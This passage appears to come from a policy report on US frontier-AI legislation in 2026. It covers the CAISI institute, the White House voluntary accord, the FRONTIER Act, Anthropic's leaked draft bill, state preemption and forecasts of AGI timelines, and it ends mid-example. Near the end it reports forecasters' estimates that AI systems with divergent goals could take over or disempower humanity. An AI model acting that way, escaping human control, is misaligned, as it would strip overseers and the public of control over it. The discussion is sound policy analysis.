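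The Colonial Pipeline attack and TSA's existing powers explain the change better than the framework does. A law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made TSA responsible for security in all forms of transport, so it could give orders to pipeline operators without a new law. Water utilities had the same NIST framework, but their regulator had weaker legal authority over cybersecurity. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency relied on an older drinking-water law to tell states to check the cybersecurity of their water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. Legal authority may not be the whole explanation, because water utilities also had not suffered an attack as disruptive as the one on Colonial Pipeline.

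CAISI is in a weaker position than either regulator. If a frontier model caused a disaster, CAISI's staff could help explain what went wrong, but they could not order other developers to fix the same flaw. Neither of the 2026 codification bills would change that. A voluntary institute is therefore likely to lead to a mandate after a disaster only if Congress passes a second law or includes some emergency power in the first.

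### The institute in the fight over SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 used federal work on AI as a reason for California to wait. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that he would prefer that too but doubted that Congress would act. On 29 August, as the bill was clearing the state legislature, AISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement in a public post and added that it was important for this to happen at the national level. He didn't mention SB 1047, but the timing suggested that he had the bill in mind.

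Representative Lofgren made the related objection that the science was too immature. She was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, and her argument implied that California should wait for bodies such as NIST to finish more of their work.

Newsom's veto message, with its approving mention of AISI's work, is the most important example because he made the decision.

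AISI was less than a year old and was already part of the case against a mandate. AISI probably didn't decide the outcome, because opponents had many other arguments, including the bill's effect on open models, and companies could have asked California to leave the matter to Congress even if AISI had never existed. The bill's supporters used AISI too, since SB 1047 would have required developers to consider its guidance.

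In July 2024, Meta and OpenAI asked Congress to authorize AISI, and that summer they also opposed California's SB 1047. They may have done so because they preferred federal rules to state ones, or because they wanted a voluntary office instead of any binding rules. Their response to a binding federal bill would be better evidence of which they wanted.

The argument seems to have lost any force it had in 2024. California, New York and Illinois enacted safety laws while the institute's testing programme was growing. Those laws require less than SB 1047 did. This is roughly what one would expect from the crowding-out experiments, but lobbying and the governors' own preferences could explain it equally well.

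### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, as pressure for legislation was growing, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new voluntary programme, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted the text.

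The signatories promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. But the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

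The accord contrasts with the government's response to the 2021 pipeline attack, when TSA issued binding orders within weeks because it had the power to do so and the administration was willing to use that power. Duball traces the new concern about safety partly to a series of AI cybersecurity incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. But in 2026 the government had no comparable power over AI developers and the president opposed new legislation, so the companies wrote their own commitments.

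In December the accord became a little more concrete. After meeting officials from the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls;
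- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that will review compliance.

The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timetable also sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Illinois's law, by contrast, will require an audit every year.

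The accord leaves room for a later law, allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Zuckerberg told journalists that the accord was only a start. Advocates have reason to be cautious about such language because they have seen it before. In July 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and five other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, which they intended to keep until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* paired them with a promise to pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, Congress still had not passed a law requiring frontier developers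 to test their models.

### Has the accord weakened demand for law?

Some people in power do treat the accord as an alternative to legislation. Duball calls it a stopgap, with Congress at an impasse and Trump still opposed to a federal law. Speaker Johnson, who attended the meeting, said that technological progress had made the House task force's earlier legislative ideas obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left some questions open. Republicans who would rather not vote for an AI bill or defy Trump can now cite the accord as a reason not to legislate.

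Broad participation could also help the accord replace a law. Five of the six signatories are leading developers of frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. If voters and officials think of the frontier industry as those five companies, participation will seem nearly complete. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which may make the accord less reassuring, since the effect in the officials' survey roughly halved when even 5% of firms stayed out.

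But the accord has not stopped lawmakers from proposing stronger rules. Cantwell proposed her framework for catastrophic risks in October, and by December members of Congress had put forward three proposals to let the government block dangerous models. Not all the signatories presented the matter as settled, either. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the signing that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

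This activity doesn't show that the accord increased demand for law. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* noted that calls for tighter rules were already growing when the companies signed. The Democrats' victory in November also changed what looked possible in Congress. Polls that asked about a specific mandate shortly before and after 29 September would be better evidence than the number of bills. So would private accounts from members who were undecided in September, explaining what made up their minds.

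If the experiments are a guide, the accord will make some mandates easier to pass and others harder. It should help compulsory audits, because the companies will already have hired auditors and written internal standards. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement is close to what the signatories have promised. Schiff's licensing bill would require much more, and its opponents can now argue that Congress should first see whether self-policing works.

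The six companies' interests may also change. They will soon be paying for auditors that Microsoft and Amazon have not promised to hire, so they might want Congress to impose the same cost on their competitors. If they ask for that in 2027, the accord will have begun to lead to a mandate, at least for audits. It will have become a substitute for one if they instead cite it as a reason for Congress to reject the FRONTIER Act, which requires little more than they have already promised.

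## Can a weak federal law lock in a weak baseline?

A federal law can lock in a weak baseline, but one that only made CAISI permanent probably wouldn't. The risk comes mostly from bills that combine a permanent CAISI, or light duties on developers, with a ban on stricter state laws.

### How a weak law lasts

Weak federal laws last for three main reasons. Some bar states from going further, which would matter a great deal for AI because states have passed all of the country's frontier safety laws. Some set the rules in the statute and give no agency the power to tighten them, so every change needs another act of Congress. Others satisfy Congress, which then moves on to other problems.

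A bill that only codified CAISI would leave state laws alone, and it could not lock in weak rules for developers because it would not set any rules for them. Obernolte's H.R. 9363 does bar governments from using information a developer gave the center to regulate that developer, but a state could still demand the same facts under its own law. The remaining risk is that Congress would consider AI safety dealt with. The crowding-out experiments give some reason to fear this, but a new incident could quickly change lawmakers' minds, and they would face no legal obstacle to acting. States could also act in the meantime.

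Preemption is harder to undo. A later Congress would have to repeal it, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Forty-one senators could therefore keep a weak law in place, even if most of Congress and most states wanted a stronger one.

### The attempts to block state laws in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in return. Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senators Cruz and Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, but Blackburn soon pulled out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

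Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill and failed again. During that effort, someone leaked a draft executive order. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported that the draft dismissed SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" about catastrophic risk. Trump signed the final order in December. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that it directed the White House science office to recommend legislation overriding any state law that conflicted with the administration's AI policy.

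The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list state laws that conflict with federal policy and explain how it might withhold broadband money from states that have them. The Federal Trade Commission had the same deadline to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what AI models produce. Both agencies missed it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

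The administration had more success against Colorado, whose law on algorithmic bias was the only one the order named, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted. In 2026 the Justice Department intervened in court against the law. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one.

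Congress had twice refused to override state laws without a federal substitute, so supporters of preemption had to offer something in return. Bullock wrote that Obernolte, who had backed the ten-year ban, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. She accepted broad preemption in exchange for substantial duties for developers.

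### The Great American AI Act

Their bargain produced a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would turn CAISI from a voluntary tester into something close to a regulator. CAISI would leave NIST and license the auditors who inspect frontier developers. Besides its $100 million a year, it could charge auditors and large developers fees to cover its costs, and spend those fees without waiting for an appropriation.

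Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire a licensed auditor, who would report every six months and have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Unlike auditors in Illinois, the federal auditors would judge whether the framework was good enough.

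They would apply a loose test, though. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were quite dangerous. A developer that refused an audit could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but Bullock found no clear penalty for one that hired an auditor, opened its files and then ignored the advice. The government also could not block a model simply because it was dangerous.

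In return, states could not pass or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still enforce laws on how people use AI and general laws that happen to cover it. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law prevents states from doing. By similar reasoning, the draft could override laws that have little to do with catastrophes, including a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

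Bullock worried more about future state laws. He expected AI's risks to become harder to deny, which would let states pass bills between 2027 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. State laws had also proved much easier to pass than federal ones. He thought that if the draft became law, the country might be stuck indefinitely with rules that were good for 2026 but inadequate later.

The draft's timing is also a problem. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For much of that year, a company could have no duty to publish a framework under either California or federal law. The audits, the preemption and CAISI's legal basis would all lapse three years after enactment, so the audits might run for only two years.

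Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but didn't think its protections justified overriding the states. Both men had endorsed a separate bill to codify CAISI earlier that year, so they didn't oppose codification itself. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

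### The original FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan changed the bargain before introducing a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, leaves out CAISI and gives the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, was already moving to codify CAISI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on 23 July.

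The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
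| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

The July bill also contains an emergency power that the June draft lacked. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop releasing it, developing it or using it internally. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could suspend the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Disobeying could cost $10 million a day.

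That power would come with a clause barring all other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The clause might have ruled out what the Commerce Department did on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock wrote that this, in practice, forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The clause would protect companies from improvised restrictions like that one, but it would also leave the government with only this procedure if Commerce were slow or unwilling to act.

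The bill's preemption of state laws is narrower than the June draft's but lasts longer, because it has no expiry date. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. They could apparently also require developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have done. But they could not require a licence, because the bill's definition of auditing includes any approval that a developer must obtain before release.

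Bullock had said that most of the AI safety community would probably support or at least tolerate a federal law that replaced only the three state frontier laws with something stronger. The July bill came close to doing this, but in their September letter to Senate leaders, the safety groups still insisted that states keep the right to go further.

The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them, but could only raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. If better methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, the Under Secretary could not bring that company under the law. A state could not require the company to disclose the risks either, because the law's preemption covers developers of every size.

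### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have outside evaluators assess developers and would override state laws on frontier AI. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but better on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

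Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, without needing a licence or meeting any standards. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Illinois's audits face a similar danger, but Illinois lawmakers could respond to a scandal by tightening the law, which Anthropic's draft would prevent them from doing.

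An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. To stop the model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question without deferring to either of them, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

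The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because state frontier laws would also be overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI objected that a federal regime that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

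At first, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the text, telling Politico that it contained "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. But safety advocates kept criticizing it, and within days the company promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

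Cimino said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's policy proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts because officials might abuse the substantial power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He added that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation.

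Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He thought a model ordered withdrawn should come down before a court reviews the order, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The FRONTIER Act works roughly that way. He also saw harm in circulating a weak draft at all, since lawmakers may treat it as the starting point for negotiation.

Critics had also complained that the draft let the government act only on a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Cimino correctly replied that these figures came from California law. The FRONTIER Act also uses them for its emergency orders. But California uses them mainly to determine what a company must disclose. If they are the condition for stopping a model, the government can't act on a danger that might kill 40 people.

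On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete bill, and that the preemption language was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The episode is encouraging in one respect, because advocates got a powerful company to back away from its own language within days, but they relied on someone leaking the draft.

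### Forty years of a weak chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act shows how long a weak safety law can last. Congress passed it in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate industrial chemicals, and did not overhaul its main provisions until 2016.

The EPA had broad powers on paper, including the power to ban a chemical, but the law's requirements made them very hard to use. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without any safety review. To make a company test one of them, the EPA usually had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without the test results. To restrict a chemical, it had to prove the risk and show that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way of dealing with it.

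The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA did not restrict another existing chemical under the same provision until Congress changed the law. Over four decades, the agency required tests for only about 200 of the original chemicals and restricted five.

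The law lasted partly because chemical companies found it tolerable. It had no expiry date, so Congress didn't have to revisit it. Between 1986 and 1992, lawmakers added sections on asbestos in schools, radon and lead paint in response to particular scares, but they left the central legal tests alone. Dealing with specific hazards this way may have reduced the pressure to reform the rest of the law.

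States helped to end the stalemate. The 1976 act overrode state rules on a chemical only after the EPA had acted on it. The EPA rarely did, so states were mostly free to write their own rules. By the late 2000s California, Maine, Washington and others had passed laws on hazardous chemicals, and the European Union had begun requiring companies to supply safety data. Manufacturers faced a growing mix of rules and customers who did not trust their products. In 2009 their main trade association backed a stronger federal law.

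Even then, reform took seven years. The 2016 act removed the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to review existing chemicals and to decide whether a new chemical was safe enough before companies could sell it. The House passed the act 403–12. In exchange, the industry got wider preemption, including a pause on new state restrictions while the EPA studies certain chemicals.

The history suggests that an agency's formal power to update rules is of little use if the legal test for using it is too demanding. Anthropic's draft would create a similar problem by making Commerce prove its case to a court that owed it no deference. The history also suggests that states can dislodge a weak federal law if it leaves them free to act. If the 1976 act had barred state chemical laws from the start, manufacturers would have had less reason to ask for reform, though European rules and worried customers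 would still have pushed them towards it.

### The case for a modest law

One statute that stayed weak for forty years doesn't show that weak laws usually do, and federal air pollution law became much stronger within seven years. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mostly paid for research and state programmes. In 1965 Congress allowed the federal government to set emission standards for cars, and in 1970 it passed one of the strictest environmental laws in the country's history. Congress acted partly because the public was increasingly angry about smog and partly because California kept up the pressure. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but exempted California, which has used the exemption ever since to set stricter standards than the federal government's.

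Some sponsors of the FRONTIER Act see it as a similar beginning. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it imperfect and "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. He argued that Congress needed a bill that could pass immediately.

Bullock opposes the June draft as written but gives the best reasons to want a federal law soon. States cannot match the federal government's staff, expertise or experience of writing technical rules. California's law allowed xAI to comply with a short, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its auditors. Federal regulators could demand more detailed frameworks and write rules for auditors, but they would need years to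 build the expertise, so Bullock wants them to begin before the danger is acute. If Congress does nothing, he expects more improvised decisions like the one on Fable 5.

This is a good argument for giving a federal agency duties and powers that can grow. It does less to justify preemption, since the agency could build the same expertise while state laws remained in force. Cimino also made the practical argument that many Republicans won't vote for a federal law that leaves states free to regulate AI themselves. If that is true, advocates have to compare a flawed package with no federal law, and which is better depends on the bill's text. The FRONTIER Act would replace state disclosure rules with stricter federal ones and add a power no state has, to stop dangerous models. Anthropic's draft would have given up much of the states' authority in return for weak audits and a power that Commerce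 might never manage to use.

### Which safeguards would help?

| | Effect on state laws | Power to update the rules | Power to stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (codification only) | None, except that states could not regulate with information developers give CAISI | No rules for developers to update | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Bars laws on model development for three years | Commerce and CAISI could write rules for three years | None |
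| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Bars new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Yearly review, but coverage thresholds could only rise | The Commerce Secretary could order a stop at once |
| Anthropic's draft | Bars state frontier laws and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | None | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court |

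A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, as federal medical privacy rules do. A floor would be the best protection against lock-in, because states could respond to new dangers while Congress was deadlocked, and companies that disliked the resulting mix of laws would have a reason to support a stronger national standard. It is also the hardest safeguard to win, because supporters of preemption are bargaining mainly for freedom from state laws, which a floor would not give them.

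An expiry date is easier to negotiate, and the June draft has one. In theory it would force Congress to reconsider, but Congress can keep renewing a temporary ban on state laws. In 1998 it barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Expiry can also remove protections that almost everybody likes. The June draft would renew a 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyber threats. Roll Call reported that the law's long-term renewal had stalled partly because of an unrelated dispute over a federal cybersecurity agency.

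The June draft is especially vulnerable to this because its duties and its preemption would expire together. Companies that disliked the audits could wait for them to end, or support renewing the preemption without them. Advocates would do better to ask for permanent duties and temporary preemption. If Congress then failed to act, developers would keep their federal obligations and states would regain their powers, so the companies would have to negotiate again.

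The power to update rules matters more for AI than for most products because the models change quickly. Congress took forty years to repair the chemicals law, and by Bullock's estimate AI might require serious regulation within two years. An agency can usually revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute, but its leaders have to choose to. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules under both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A hostile secretary could leave the rules weak for years, or loosen them. Updating powers therefore work best alongside a federal floor, which would let states act when the agency would not. If advocates can't get a floor, they could at least ask for deadlines that courts can enforce and coverage thresholds that the agency can lower as well as raise.

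## How does each choice fare if timelines are short?

If dangerous AI is likely within a year or so, advocates will probably run out of time to win a mandate, whether they push to codify the institute first or press for a mandate at once. If they have three or more years, codifying first can be worthwhile, provided it makes Congress much more willing to pass a mandate.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

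Several prominent forecasters gave substantial odds to AI matching or overtaking human experts before 2030, but they forecast different events, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He once put the chance of it by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects human-level ability across a broad range of cognition within two to three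 years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

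Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because laboratories can use a method that works without a new theory of why it does. He also cites METR, an evaluation organisation whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's use of AI probably explained most of the speed-up.

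Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power. In that scenario, better models use the same chips more efficiently to build still better models, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that such a speed-up will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

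Paul Christiano, AISI's former head of AI safety, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a reason to add some time to the forecasts of Legg and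 Hassabis and to be wary of anyone who is confident that nothing will happen for a decade.

Advocates who accept one of these forecasts still have to estimate when AI would become dangerous, which could be before or after the milestone in the forecast. A model could help someone make a pathogen without being generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent model might be safe.

### How long each route has taken

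Four intervals give a rough idea of how fast each kind of measure moves.

| Route | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding the institute, to its first testing agreements | 1 November 2023 | 29 August 2024 | 10 months |
| Codifying it, from the introduction of S. 4178 | 18 April 2024 | Not done by early December 2026 | Nearly 32 months so far |
| Binding state law, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 taking effect | February 2024 | 1 January 2026 | About 23 months |
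| White House accord, to its first deadline | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 months |

The institute started quickly because it needed no vote. In its first agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it early access to their major new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024).

Codifying a voluntary AI institute, supposedly the easy request, has taken longer than California took to go from its first frontier safety bill, through a veto, to a binding law in force. Part of the difference is that California's legislature passes far more bills than Congress does. But even a popular federal bill can move slowly, as S. 4178, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), did. It eventually had nine sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. The Senate Commerce Committee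 had approved it by October 2024 but did not report it to the full Senate until 18 December, according to U.S. Congress records. By then, eight months had passed since its introduction, and the bill died with the outgoing Congress about two weeks later.

It took 23 months to get SB 53, a disclosure law. If the effort to get limits on release began in February 2024, it had gone 34 months without producing a law by December 2026.

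The voluntary accord was the fastest option because it required the least. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the White House had not released the accord's full details on the day of the signing.

A law's requirements also take time to come into force after it passes. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, because it mostly required companies to publish documents that many of them already had. Illinois will not require audits until almost 18 months after its governor signed the law. The longer delay is probably more typical of a mandate that needs auditors or a new regulator.

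### The case for asking now

People with short timelines can argue that codifying a voluntary institute first may leave no time to pass a mandate. If Congress passes a codification bill in 2028 and dangerous AI arrives that year, it won't matter that the bill would have made a mandate easier to pass in 2030. Even Leicht, who thinks advocates pressed for mandates too early, accepted that anyone who saw only one chance should have pressed harder.

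Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone whose forecast weighs against relying on a voluntary institute. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Unless those companies slow down substantially, he told Patel, humans will probably lose control within a couple of years to AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. A permanent office that tests the models companies volunteer would not slow anyone down, so on his view it can't be advocates' main request.

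Christiano adds a reason to think the second step gets harder. He wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that stopping in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be far riskier, because China could steal the technology and carry on. A government that tried to impose a pause late would face the same problem.

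Christiano addresses his proposal to the laboratories, which could act on it without waiting for a law. If the danger is six to twelve months away, persuading a few chief executives may be the only approach fast enough to matter. As with other voluntary measures, though, no one could force the laboratories to comply.

Urgency also does not make a demand more likely to succeed. Advocates could be right that the country needs licensing by 2027 and still get nothing by asking for it. Erdil, for one, thinks it is too early to pause. An advocate who agrees with Kokotajlo about the danger therefore still has to choose which binding law to seek, and a narrow power that takes effect immediately could be more useful than a licensing regime that starts in 2029.

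Leicht's worry about credibility also applies to predicted dates. Advocates who tell Congress in 2026 that catastrophe is probably two years away will be easier to dismiss in 2029 if nothing has happened. Someone confident in a short timeline will not worry about this, but a movement whose members disagree about dates should.

### The case for relying on existing testers

The same forecasts could instead favor codifying the voluntary institute. If a mandate would come too late, advocates might do more good by strengthening the testing that already happens.

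In his and his colleagues' survey of the December 2026 bills, Shakeel Hashim called the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect "a very, very long wait", given how fast AI was advancing. He still called the act the strongest of the three bills and hoped that Congress would seize the opportunity, and he didn't conclude that advocates should settle for voluntary testing. No prominent advocate seems to have argued publicly that only existing testing capacity can help if timelines are short.

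CAISI's testing could matter even if Congress does nothing. It has agreements with five developers and could test a new model next month. It cannot block a release, but officials who learn of a danger from its tests may have other powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5.

This is a poor argument for codification, however, because the existing testing capacity doesn't depend on a statute. A statute would mainly protect the office from later administrations, and the next president takes office in January 2029. Kokotajlo and Christiano both put a large share of the danger before then. Advocates who agree should care more about CAISI's budget, staff and access to models during 2027 than about its legal status in the 2030s. Obernolte's codification bill would help a little by allowing higher pay for a few experts, but Congress could provide more money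 through annual spending bills without codifying CAISI.

Existing testing also has a gap where these forecasters see the most danger, in AI systems that do AI research inside a company, possibly long before the public can use them. By August 2026, Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures that Patel cites. A test shortly before public release could come months after a model had begun helping to build its successor. To be useful on short timelines, CAISI's agreements would need to give it early access to models that companies use only internally. The SAFE AI Act would require tests of these models, but a voluntary institute would have to persuade each company to agree.

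### A worked example

A simple model shows how the trade-off between speed and preparation depends on timelines. It is an illustration, and all its inputs are invented. It has four:

- *h* is the yearly rate at which dangerous AI arrives;
- *r* is the yearly rate at which Congress passes a mandate;
- *L* is the number of years between a mandate's passage and its taking effect;
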